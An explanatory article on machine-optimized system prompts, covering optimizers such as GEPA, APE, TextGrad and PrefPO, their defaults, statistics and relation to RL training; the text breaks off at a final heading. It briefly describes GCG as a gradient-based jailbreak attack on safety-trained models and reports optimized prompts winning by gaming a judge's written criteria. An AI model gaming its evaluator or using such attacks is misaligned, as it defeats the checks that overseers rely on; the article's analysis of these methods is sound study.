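# Machine-Optimized System Prompts as Unreviewed Specifications of Model Behavior

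## What is a machine-optimized system prompt, and in what sense is it a specification?

A machine-optimized system prompt is a set of instructions for a language model, selected by a search program for scoring well on some measure. A person usually supplies the measure and a first draft. Software then rewrites the draft, runs the model with each new version and keeps the versions that score higher. The highest-scoring version can go into a product, where it shapes every conversation.

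A language model is a program that continues text, one word or part of a word at a time. Apart from some randomness, the continuation depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers its maker set during training, and on the text it is given. Developers of chat products supply some of that text before the user types anything. This opening text, called the system prompt, may give the model a role, rules, facts about a company or a format for answers. The user normally doesn't see it.

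A developer who wants a model to behave differently can change its weights or its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of training in which a scorer rates the model's attempts at tasks, and the weights shift to make highly scored outputs more likely. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that many of the best models are available only through an online interface. Fine-tuning these models may be impossible, but changing the prompt requires only permission to send the model text.

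Prompt optimization takes the scoring from RL and uses it to choose words. The rule or judge that turns an output into a number is the metric. It might check for an exact match with a known answer, count the software tests that a program passes, or ask a second model for a grade. One attempt at one task, followed by scoring, is a rollout. The first draft is the seed prompt, and the model that will run under the finished text is the target model. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on one widely used optimizer, set the problem out formally. Simplified to a single prompt and fixed weights, it reads:

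best prompt = arg max over π of E[ μ(Φ(x; π, θ), m) ]

Here x is a task, m is whatever the scorer needs to grade it, π is the prompt, θ is the weights, Φ is the system that produces the output, and μ is the metric, which runs from 0 to 1. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest average score over the tasks. The expression has no term for whether the prompt is true, brief, or what anyone intended.

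Commercial tools work in much the same way. The standard call in Comet's *Opik Agent Optimizer API Reference* takes a prompt, a dataset, a metric and a limit on the number of trials, which defaults to ten.

### One instruction before and after the search

Agrawal and colleagues give an example from a system that answers questions whose answers are spread across several documents. The system searches with the user's question, summarizes what it found, and then searches again for whatever is still missing. The seed prompt for the step that writes the second search query was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." After optimization for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt for that step was a document with headings, and even the excerpt in the paper runs to several hundred words.

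| | Seed prompt | Optimized prompt, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Produce a query | Write a query for documents that the first search missed and the answer needs |
| Lessons | None | First-search documents often cover one entity; the missing ones often concern a broader or connected one |
| Prohibitions | None | Do not paraphrase the question or repeat facts already in the summary |
| Examples | None | If the summary gives a small parish's population and the question concerns the wider region, search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011"; if it covers a song and the question asks for the album, look for the album |
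| Procedure | None | Look in the summary for an entity that could hold the answer, then write a precise query about it |
| Output | A query | One clear question or keyword phrase |

Most of this is sensible advice that a person could have written. The Madeira line is odder. It looks like a detail from one training question that was turned into a general example. The search scores whole prompts, so an engineer reading the results can tell that the full text beat its rivals, but not whether that line helped.

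Between 2020 and 2025, prompt optimizers stopped needing a model's weights and began to produce text that a person might have written. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, used a model's gradients to find trigger words, so it needed the weights, and its output was often ungrammatical. In 2022, RLPrompt trained a small network with reinforcement learning to pick prompt words, while APE had a language model propose whole instructions and kept the ones that scored best. OPRO (2023) showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one. DSPy, a software framework from the same year, optimizes the prompts in a chain of model calls. Also in 2023, Pryzant and colleagues published a method that treats written criticism of a prompt as if it were a mathematical gradient. TextGrad (2024) built that analogy into a general toolkit, though Melcer and colleagues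 have since argued that the analogy does not explain why such methods work. GEPA (2025) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search.

### Two meanings of "specification"

A specification, in the ordinary sense, states how something is meant to behave, so that people can check its actual behavior against that statement. OpenAI's Model Spec is an example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and names humans, rather than the model, as its primary audience. Dozens of people have contributed text to it. It usually describes behavior up to about three months ahead, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, the company treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the document.

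The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, and still describes the document as an account of how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

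Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the company's intentions for the values and behavior of its model, Claude, and warns that the behavior might not always live up to them. But its main intended reader is Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training, so it also helps to produce the behavior. People can still compare the intentions with the behavior and decide which of them to correct.

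In the second sense, a specification is the text that the machine runs on, whether or not it matches what anyone intended. Programmers sometimes use the word this way when they say that the code is the specification. A deployed system prompt is a specification in this sense. The model's weights affect behavior at least as much, but a developer can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. A prompt that a person wrote is normally a specification in both senses. For example, someone who wants short replies adds a line asking for them, and the replies get shorter. An optimized prompt is a specification only in the second sense. Its instructions and headings look like policy, but each rule survived because the prompt containing it scored well.

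The people who ran the search expressed their intentions in the seed prompt, the examples and above all the metric. Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) describe a clear case at Dropbox in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*. Human evaluators first rated a sample of internal chats on five dimensions, including whether the agent followed the user's intent and whether it chose the right context. Engineers used those ratings to calibrate model-based judges, which then scored candidate system prompts for the company's live chat agent. Dropbox set out what it wanted in the rating rubric, and the system prompt is a text that did well under that rubric. Jumani and Meyerzon describe a systematic search over "the instructions, constraints, examples, and policies that shape model behavior".

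The difference shows when a model doesn't do what its text says. If Claude acts against its constitution, Anthropic knows that something has gone wrong. If a target model ignores a rule in its optimized prompt and still scores well, nobody has grounds for complaint, because the rule was never a statement of what anyone wanted. More worryingly, a model may exactly follow an optimized rule that no one at the company would have approved. An auditor who checks conduct against such a prompt is testing only whether the model follows it, and needs some other document to find out whether anyone wants the model to follow it.

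An engineer can read the winning prompt, agree with all of it and adopt it as the team's policy. Many human policies also start as drafts by people with no authority and become official when a manager signs them. How much that approval means depends on how carefully the manager reviewed the draft before signing.

### Three ways a prompt can go unreviewed

In the simplest sense, a prompt is unreviewed when nobody has read it. Optimizers do return the text, so people can read it. The tool in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) returns the original and final prompts with scores, cost estimates and response times, but a hurried team can compare the numbers and deploy the new prompt without reading it. Dropbox's engineers partly guarded against this by limiting most edits to small, targeted changes, which are easier to read. They also added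 automated checks on structure, completeness, caching and size, which catch malformed prompts but can pass a prompt that no human has read.

Someone may also have read the prompt without testing what its parts do. *Automating Prompt Iterations with Amazon Bedrock Advanced Prompt Optimization* describes a test of the AWS tool by Caylent, a cloud consultancy. The task was to extract 29 fields of data from bills of lading (shipping documents), using 50 evaluation records and three models. The optimized prompts were all longer and scored higher overall, but one field got worse in all three runs. Someone who read the prompts carefully, or who checked only the overall score, would probably have approved them, because the loss was visible only in a field-by-field comparison.

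The hardest case is a prompt that people have read and tested, but whose effects they still could not have predicted from the words. Melcer and colleagues optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and in some runs deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers labeled as correct. They found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three test sets, though there should have been one if prompts improve by absorbing true lessons from the examples. The stronger evidence comes from the runs that did not use a validation set to pick the winning prompt, which had thirty trials per condition. The runs that did use one had only five, too few to rule out even large effects. The team's best explanation is that optimization mostly improves the format of answers and adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding "unknown".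 If they are right, readers will often be mistaken when they attribute the score to the prompt's most specific and learned-looking passages.

Human-written prompts can surprise people too. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that some companies keep old models running beside new ones because their prompts had become tied to the behavior of a particular model and an upgrade could break the product. Still, the person who wrote a line usually remembers its purpose and can check whether the line still serves it. For an optimized line, there is at most a log of the reasons that the optimizer model generated when it wrote the revision.

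### How common the practice is

There is no reliable count of how many deployed system prompts were produced by an optimizer. Companies mostly keep their production systems private, and where no law requires them to disclose a prompt, outsiders can't see its text or any record of its origin.

Tools for optimizing prompts are easy to find. AWS added its evaluation-driven optimizer in May 2026; a developer supplies prompt templates, sample inputs and either a metric or a short description of what counts as good, and can run the search on up to five models at once. AWS's *Optimize a prompt* describes a simpler feature that rewrites one short prompt without any evaluation data, so "prompt optimization" on a product page need not involve a search. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* uses human annotations, written critiques and grader results, and requires as few as three rows of data. The same page said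 that OpenAI's Evals platform was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so the big providers are not only adding such services.

Machine-optimized prompts have also been deployed, for example at Dropbox, where the search produced six candidate prompts in its first two weeks, compared with five manual changes in the month before. Jumani and Meyerzon report that the launch reduced incomplete answers by 26% and instances of missing key aspects of a request by 13%. Total token use (tokens are the units of text that models process and providers bill for) fell by 5.4%, they report.

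The best figure for the field comes from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 deployed agents for which they had an answer, 9% (about five) used a prompt optimizer, 34% used handwritten prompts, and 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a model's help. Only one of the interviewed teams had explored automated optimization, and interviewees said they preferred methods they could control and interpret.

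Five systems is little evidence, and the survey team warns against treating its numbers as fixed prevalence estimates. The sample may well lean toward enthusiasts, since the team recruited partly through Berkeley's own AI events and courses. The team also had no obvious motive to play down optimizers, since Lakshya Agrawal, the first author of GEPA, co-wrote the survey. However, the survey closed about half a year before AWS released its tool.

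Other surveys use different questions and have very different results. The *AI Builders Survey 2025*, run by an investor, reports that 88% of respondents use automated methods for improving context. That category includes more than prompt optimization, so the gap between 88% and 9% probably reflects differences in definitions more than in practice.

Figures on evaluation are more informative, because a team needs scored examples to optimize a prompt. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 people who build with AI. The most common way of judging outputs was manual review or "vibe checks", at 61%, followed by using a model as judge at 41% and curated test sets at 27%. In a community survey by DataTalks.Club, 17% had automated evaluation and 31% did not evaluate systematically. Many teams would therefore have to build a metric before they could run an optimizer properly.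 Machine-optimized prompts were probably a small minority of deployed system prompts at the end of 2025. The share has likely grown since, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

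## How does an optimizer write a prompt?

In most optimizers, a language model writes each new draft of the prompt. This optimizer model is often stronger and more expensive than the target model that follows the drafts. *GEPA in depth*, the DSPy framework's official guide to running GEPA, recommends this split because the program calls the optimizer model rarely and the target model very often.

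Optimizers differ mainly in what information they give the optimizer model about earlier attempts and how they choose which draft to improve next. GEPA is a good example to study closely because its paper gives the whole procedure as pseudocode.

### GEPA step by step

The developer supplies a seed prompt, some examples, a metric and a budget of rollouts. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the program then does the following:

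1. It splits the examples into a feedback set, which supplies material for rewriting, and a validation set, which ranks the prompts. It scores the seed prompt on every validation example.
2. It picks one prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the seed. If the system chains several model calls, each with its own prompt, it works on these prompts in turn.
3. It draws a small batch from the feedback set (three examples in the paper's experiments) and runs the target model on them.
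4. It sends the optimizer model the current prompt, the transcripts of those attempts, their scores and some written feedback, and asks for a new version.
5. It runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score hasn't risen, it discards the rewrite.
6. If the score has risen, it adds the rewrite to the pool and scores it on every validation example.
7. It goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

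The wording comes from step 4. GEPA collects text from the evaluator as well as the score. On HotpotQA, the document-search benchmark behind the Madeira prompt, this feedback lists the documents the system still had to find. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints such as "answer only with yes or no", it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke.

GEPA's standing instructions to the optimizer model matter just as much. They tell it to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put this in the new prompt, since the target model may not have it later. They also tell it to include any general strategy that seemed to work. The optimizer model was shown a few examples and told to save their facts, which probably explains how a detail about Madeira ended up in a prompt about writing search queries.

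The paper also includes successive versions of a prompt for PUPA, a privacy benchmark. The target model has to rewrite a user's private request so that an outside model can help without learning who the user is. The seed prompt contained little more than this instruction, and scored 82.26 out of 100 during the search. The first rewrite in the line that led to the best prompt was a five-part guide on removing names, dates and links, and scored 90.99. Later versions reached 94.44 and 94.67 by adding cases, such as replacing a course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor". More than two thirds of the total gain came from the first rewrite. A still later version contains a person's full name, presumably from a training example, to illustrate what the model should remove.

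The check in step 5 takes few rollouts, but it is weak. If the old and new prompts both have a 50% chance of success on every example, the new one will still beat the old one on a batch of three about 34% of the time. Scoring on the validation set has to filter out these lucky rewrites, and it uses most of the rollouts. With 300 validation examples, a rejected rewrite uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. The HotpotQA run on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, used 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 21 accepted rewrites.

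### Which prompt gets rewritten next

An obvious rule for step 2 would be to rewrite whichever prompt has the best average so far. GEPA instead looks at each validation example separately and notes which prompts have the highest score on it. It then picks a prompt at random, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best or tied for best. Here is how the rule works with three prompts and four validation tasks:

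| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Best or tied | Chance of a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 3 tasks | 3/5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 2 tasks | 2/5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | none | 0 |

The counts add up to five because A and B tie on task 3. B has the higher average, so GEPA would return B if the budget ended now. But GEPA rewrites A more often, because A beats B on task 1 and a descendant of A might keep that strength while improving on task 2. C isn't the best on any task, so GEPA drops it from the draw.

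GEPA also removes a prompt if another one scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A prompt scoring 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 would tie with A on task 1 but score lower than A on the other three, so GEPA would not rewrite it.

When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the rule can stop GEPA from trying to improve the prompt with the highest average. If we add a prompt that scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.35, its average of 0.60 is the highest, so GEPA would return it as the winner. But GEPA would never try to improve it, because it is second best on every task. This can't happen when the metric only marks answers right or wrong, because the prompt with the most right answers is then always tied for best on at least one task.

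Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3 8B by changing only how the program chose prompts to rewrite. Over four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points on the seed prompts. Always rewriting the top scorer gained 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the best four gained 5.1. In the search tree they show, the top-scorer rule found one improvement and then used the rest of the budget without finding another. On IFBench, its final prompt scored 30.4, below the seed's 36.9. The comparison covers one small model, but the differences are large.

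### Why the winning score is not a held-out test

GEPA selects the prompt that scores highest on the validation set, so that score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and the validation set has 15 questions. On average, the highest score among them will be about 74%. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 24 points, even if every answer was graded correctly.

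*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) ran searches of about that size on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its optimizer was much simpler than GEPA, but it also used validation questions to pick the winning prompt. With GPT-4.1 Mini, that prompt scored 80.0% on the validation questions and 48.0% on the test. With Qwen3 8B, the scores were 66.7% and 55.3%. A model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always misses others, so its results are less random than coin flips, and luck may not explain the whole gap. The drop was larger on IFBench, from 96.7% to 51.5%, but the IFBench test deliberately uses kinds of constraint that are absent from the training data.

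Tripling the search budget on a set of math problems raised the validation score and lowered the test score. Chen's results come mostly from single runs, and Chen did not measure the gap between validation and test scores for GEPA, although the same mechanism applies to it. GEPA's experiments used larger validation sets, of 45 to 300 examples, which make lucky scores less likely, and Agrawal and colleagues reported their main results on separate test sets.

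If developers supply no validation set, both DSPy and GEPA's own interface reuse the training examples for validation by default. The optimizer then chooses among prompts using the same examples whose details went into them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a safer arrangement, with one set for finding failures, a second for choosing among the rewrites and a third for the final evaluation only.

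### Other ways to search

The simplest alternative is to write many prompts and keep the best one. APE, introduced by Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, shows a model five inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced them. It collects a number of guesses, scores them on a random part of the training data, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples. An optional stage asks for variations on the best guesses, but it rarely changed the winner, so Zhou and colleagues left it off by default. The optimizer model never receives the target model's mistakes, and it usually writes a short instruction.

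Chen's simple optimizer is a modern version of APE, built to find out how much the added complexity of newer methods helps. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average score of 61.14 with 55% fewer rollouts. Its prompts were also much shorter, at 1,459 characters on PUPA against GEPA's 6,074. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA (65 to 59) and on the math problems. So reading transcripts may help much more on tasks that require several steps of reasoning than on tasks that mainly require following a format. These were single runs, however, and although the averages tied, each optimizer led by a sizable margin on some benchmarks.

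TextGrad keeps one current prompt and revises it in steps. Each step takes three calls to the optimizer model, and the instructions Melcer and colleagues used for this kind of method strictly separate the calls' tasks. The first call criticizes the target model's outputs without mentioning the prompt, the second turns that criticism into advice about the prompt, and the third applies the advice. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. They ran 12 steps on batches of three examples and kept a new prompt only when its validation score rose. Accuracy on school math problems rose from 72.9% to 81.1%. The final prompt told the model to restate the problem, break it into small steps and check its calculations, advice that would suit almost any math test.

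All of these methods need a score for each attempt. PrefPO (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) can work from a comparison instead. It runs two prompts and shows both sets of outputs to a judge model, along with a plain-language description of what counts as good. The judge picks the better set and explains why. PrefPO then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt and adds the result to the pool. The judge never sees the prompts, so a prompt can't win through wording that doesn't improve its outputs. It can still win by gaming the written criteria, which Singhal and colleagues found to be common. In their tests, PrefPO's prompts reached up to 4.7 times their original length, and TextGrad's up to 14.7 times.

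Another family of optimizers trains the model that writes the prompts. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one copy of a small Qwen model to write system prompts and a second, frozen copy to answer questions under them. RL updated the writer's weights, with the share of correct answers as the reward. The writer in *p1* received only a fixed request, while the one in *RLPE* (2026) also receives scored transcripts of the target model's attempts. Both produce prompts in ordinary language, but RLPrompt, an early method of this kind, often produced ungrammatical ones. Training the writer doesn't always help much. When Chen removed the weight updates from an RL-based optimizer called StablePrompt, accuracy on classification tasks stayed within half a point, although it fell by 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge.

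Two families of methods don't use an optimizer model, but they need the target model's weights. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on safety-trained models, starts from a string of filler tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a chosen output more likely, tests a sample of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The procedure doesn't favor readable text, so the result is usually gibberish.

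A soft prompt consists of vectors instead of words. A vector is a list of numbers, and a model turns each token into one before processing it. Gradient descent can adjust a soft prompt's vectors directly, even if they match no word. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) treats soft prompts and discrete text as separate search spaces. Zhou and colleagues noted that the online interfaces to many models may not provide the gradients needed to optimize soft prompts.

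| Family | Example | What guides the search | Access needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and select | APE | Scores | Text in and out | A short instruction |
| Score history | OPRO | Earlier prompts with their scores | Text in and out | An instruction |
| Textual gradients | TextGrad | A model's criticism of the outputs | Text in and out | General advice, often long |
| Reflection with evolution | GEPA | Transcripts, scores and written feedback | Text in and out | A long guide with facts about the task |
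| Pairwise preference | PrefPO | A judge's choice between two sets of outputs | Text in and out | A revised prompt |
| Trained prompt writer | p1, RLPE | A reward that changes the writer's weights | Text in and out | Usually ordinary prose |
| Token search | GCG | Gradients and trial swaps | Weights | A string of tokens, rarely readable |
| Soft prompt | None named here | Gradients | Weights | Vectors |

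*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts methods differently, by how they propose new candidates, and classes GEPA as a hybrid. The middle column of the table, which shows what guides the search, is probably more useful to a reviewer because that material can leave traces in the prompt. A prompt from APE can contain facts from the examples, and one from GEPA can also contain phrases from the evaluator's feedback.

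### Where people make choices

A person can influence a GEPA run at several points, but at many of them the software uses a default if the person doesn't choose. The defaults below come from DSPy's guide and from *optimize*, the reference page for GEPA's own interface.

| What a person can set | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | No default; the developer must supply a prompt or program |
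| Training examples | No default |
| Validation examples | The program reuses the training examples |
| Metric | DSPy requires one; GEPA's interface has a stock evaluator called ContainsAnswerEvaluator |
| Feedback wording | In DSPy, the optimizer model gets one stock sentence stating the score |
| Instructions to the optimizer model | GEPA uses its built-in template |
| Optimizer model | DSPy uses the model already configured for the program |
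| Stopping rule | No default; the developer must set a budget or another condition |

DSPy passes the evaluator's text to the optimizer model word for word, so an engineer who writes an error message for a grading script is, in effect, helping to write the system prompt. An error message about an overly long answer, for example, may well lead to a rule about length in the next draft.

The choice of data can decide whether the search works at all. Gao and colleagues trained their prompt writer on 30 AIME problems and saw no improvement. They then picked just two of the problems, and the resulting prompt improved results on several other reasoning benchmarks. To explain this, they split the variation in measured scores into luck and real differences between prompts. Suppose that N prompts each get M tries at one question, and that prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ, with an average of p̄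 over all the prompts. The expected variance of the measured scores is:

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is luck, which shrinks as the number of tries per prompt, M, grows, and the second is the real difference between prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 40% and 60%, luck contributes 0.12/M and the real difference 0.01, so each prompt needs 12 tries before the real difference is as large as the luck. Adding questions also reduces the luck, but it can erase the real difference, because a prompt that helps with one math problem may hurt on another. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, training on 64 questions worked well. Gao and colleagues' two AIME problems were the pair that best separated good prompts from bad ones.

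Newer optimizers partly automate the choice of examples. *APEX* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating every example as equally informative, and selects its data as the search goes on. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses the examples for each rewrite based on the current prompt's performance and the structure of the task.

The stopping rule determines how many candidate prompts the optimizer compares. The sample code in GEPA's public repository optimizes a prompt for AIME and stops after 150 scored attempts. With the 45 validation problems used in the GEPA paper, scoring the seed prompt takes 45 attempts and each accepted rewrite takes 51, so the optimizer would choose from about three candidates. DSPy's "heavy" preset aims for 18. Comparing more candidates raises the chance that one of them is good, but also the chance that the chosen prompt scored highest by luck.

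No person has to do anything between the start and end of a run. A random draw picks the batch, the optimizer model identifies what went wrong and writes the remedy, and the scores determine which drafts are kept. A developer can write a custom proposal function to limit what the drafts may contain, but the default has no such limits. Unless the developer turns on DSPy's track_stats setting, the finished program includes the winning instructions but not the rejected candidates, their scores or the line of drafts that led to the winner.

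## Is prompt optimization a form of training?

Like a training run, a prompt optimizer takes in examples, a metric and a budget, and returns a system that behaves differently. Prompt optimization is therefore training if the word means a loop that changes behavior to raise a score. The evidence is much weaker that it is training in the sense of absorbing the content of the examples, as a network does when it memorizes its training data.

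### One objective for prompts and weights

The formula in the first section kept the weights fixed. Agrawal and colleagues wrote the original with both the prompt and the weights free to change. For a single prompt, it reads:

(best prompt, best weights) = arg max over (π, θ) of E[ μ(Φ(x; π, θ), m) ]

The purpose of this form is to compare methods that change the prompt, such as GEPA, with methods that change the weights, such as RL.

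A program can also change both the prompt and the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between GEPA and RL, mostly on Qwen3 8B. Before every six RL updates, their program ran GEPA on the upcoming problems, then trained the model on those problems with several of the best prompts. On two of the three main tasks, the combination reached the best accuracy of RL alone in a third as many training steps. At equal scores, it also shifted the model's output probabilities up to 70% less from the original's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Apparently, the prompts contained some of what RL would otherwise have put into the weights.

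*P^2O* (2026) also runs GEPA and RL in one loop, and its experiments count rollouts from both toward the same total. One experiment compares RL with eight attempts per problem to a combination that uses six attempts for RL and two for improving prompts.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, then adjusts the weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B with the same seed prompts, and GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

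| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (document search) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact-checking by document search) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (math competition) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
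| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher on average. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35-fold figure is from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its final prompt. Over the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts.

Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two document-search tasks. On the other four, its average lead was less than a point, and on AIME it lost by six. A likely reason is that the written feedback on both search tasks listed the documents that were still missing, while GRPO received only a score. The two methods therefore differ in the feedback they use as well as in whether they change the prompt or the weights, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

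GRPO might also have done better with more resources. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects run it with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their own runs mostly used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, although full fine-tuning on HoVer showed a similar gap. The evidence that GEPA beats RL comes from one small model. GEPA also gained 12.2 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, but they did not run RL on that model and compared GEPA only with other prompt optimizers.

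Tiwari, Agrawal and colleagues write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites other studies in which the better method depended on the task. Still, a prompt search can change a model's scores as much as a modest RL run does.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation turns the effect of a prompt into a change in the weights. A model running with the prompt acts as the teacher for a copy running without it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the quantity that training should make as small as possible:

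L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is a body of text, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy in training, and D_KL is the KL divergence. The loss is zero when the copy without the prompt gives every next token the same probability as the original does with the prompt. For example, if a prompt raises the chance that a reply opens with "Certainly" from 10% to 60%, training pushes the copy toward 60% without the prompt. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) found in *Learning by Distilling Context* that developers can repeat the process to overwrite old instructions with new ones.

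Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, distilled two machine-optimized system prompts into model weights, one for medical questions and one for detecting hateful posts. In their method, a copy of the model writes answers without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the prompted original. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.4% of the medical questions correctly without the optimized prompt, 72.2% with it, and 76.7% after distillation, with the prompt removed. The distilled models beat the prompted originals in all six pairings of model and task.

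A copy can outperform the original. Ye and colleagues also saw this on math and games, where they attributed it to the copy having been trained on data that the original never had. In those experiments they also kept whichever version of the copy scored highest on the test. If they did that here too, luck accounts for some of the gain.

Distilling a prompt into a model's weights doesn't exactly replace the prompt either. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled model the original prompt again lowered accuracy in most settings and made some correct answers wrong. If distillation only moved the prompt's effect into the weights, restoring the prompt should have made little difference.

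Still, a company could optimize a prompt, distill it into the model's weights and delete the text. The resulting model would behave much as the original did under the prompt. It would be odd to say that only the distillation counts as training, since optimizing the prompt had already determined most of the new behavior. The conversion can also run in reverse. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) takes a loss normally used for fine-tuning and minimizes it over the system prompt instead of the weights.

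### What happens when the answers are wrong

A conventional neural network can learn wrong answers from its training data, but it then does worse on new questions. As the first section described, Melcer and colleagues saw no significant drop in accuracy when they gave a prompt optimizer wrong answers. For each of their three test sets, the optimizer went through 30 training questions once, in batches of three, and rewrote the prompt after each batch. To create the wrong answers, they moved the correct answer for each science question along by one option, gave the logic puzzles random answers, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each arithmetic answer.

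The researchers tested two ways of writing a new prompt, TextGrad's three-call procedure and a single call, and two ways of deciding whether to keep it. In the "naive" runs, the optimizer accepted every rewrite. In the "validated" runs, it wrote three versions at a time and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 separate questions. Combining these methods gives four comparisons between right and wrong labels on each of the three test sets, or twelve in all.

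The strength of this result depends on statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Melcer and colleagues assumed a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Each naive comparison, with thirty trials per condition, had a 79% chance of detecting it, while each validated comparison, with five, had a 12% chance. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to have caused large harm in the naive runs, but either kind of run could have missed a small effect.

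On the logic puzzles, leaving out the answers hurt performance more than supplying wrong ones. Naive runs without an answer key did significantly worse than runs with a correct one (p = 0.0022 for the single call and p < 0.0001 for the three-call procedure). This fits the team's view that the optimizer mostly picks up format and general advice, since even a wrong answer shows what a finished answer looks like. The other two test sets showed no such drop.

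In a second experiment, the optimizer made ten passes over the same 30 examples, with five trials per test set. Fine-tuning for that long on so little data would normally keep raising accuracy on the training questions while accuracy on new ones stalled or fell. Here, training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one, and Melcer and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the optimized prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce them.

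The score had a clearer effect when it was used to choose among several drafts. In further logic-puzzle runs with a second model as critic, picking the best of five rewrites beat accepting every rewrite (p = 0.0014), while checking one rewrite at a time gave no significant improvement (p = 0.44). In an exploratory test on arithmetic, wrong answers in the validation set also hurt performance, though the test had only five trials and the p-value was just under the threshold. So the examples may matter more for selecting a prompt than for writing it.

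These results come from one target model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may not hold for every optimizer. GEPA prompts its optimizer model to save facts from the examples, so its prompts could include more of them, whether or not they are correct. In earlier work on OPRO with older models, scores kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt, which leaves less for later steps to add.

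### How much a prompt could memorize

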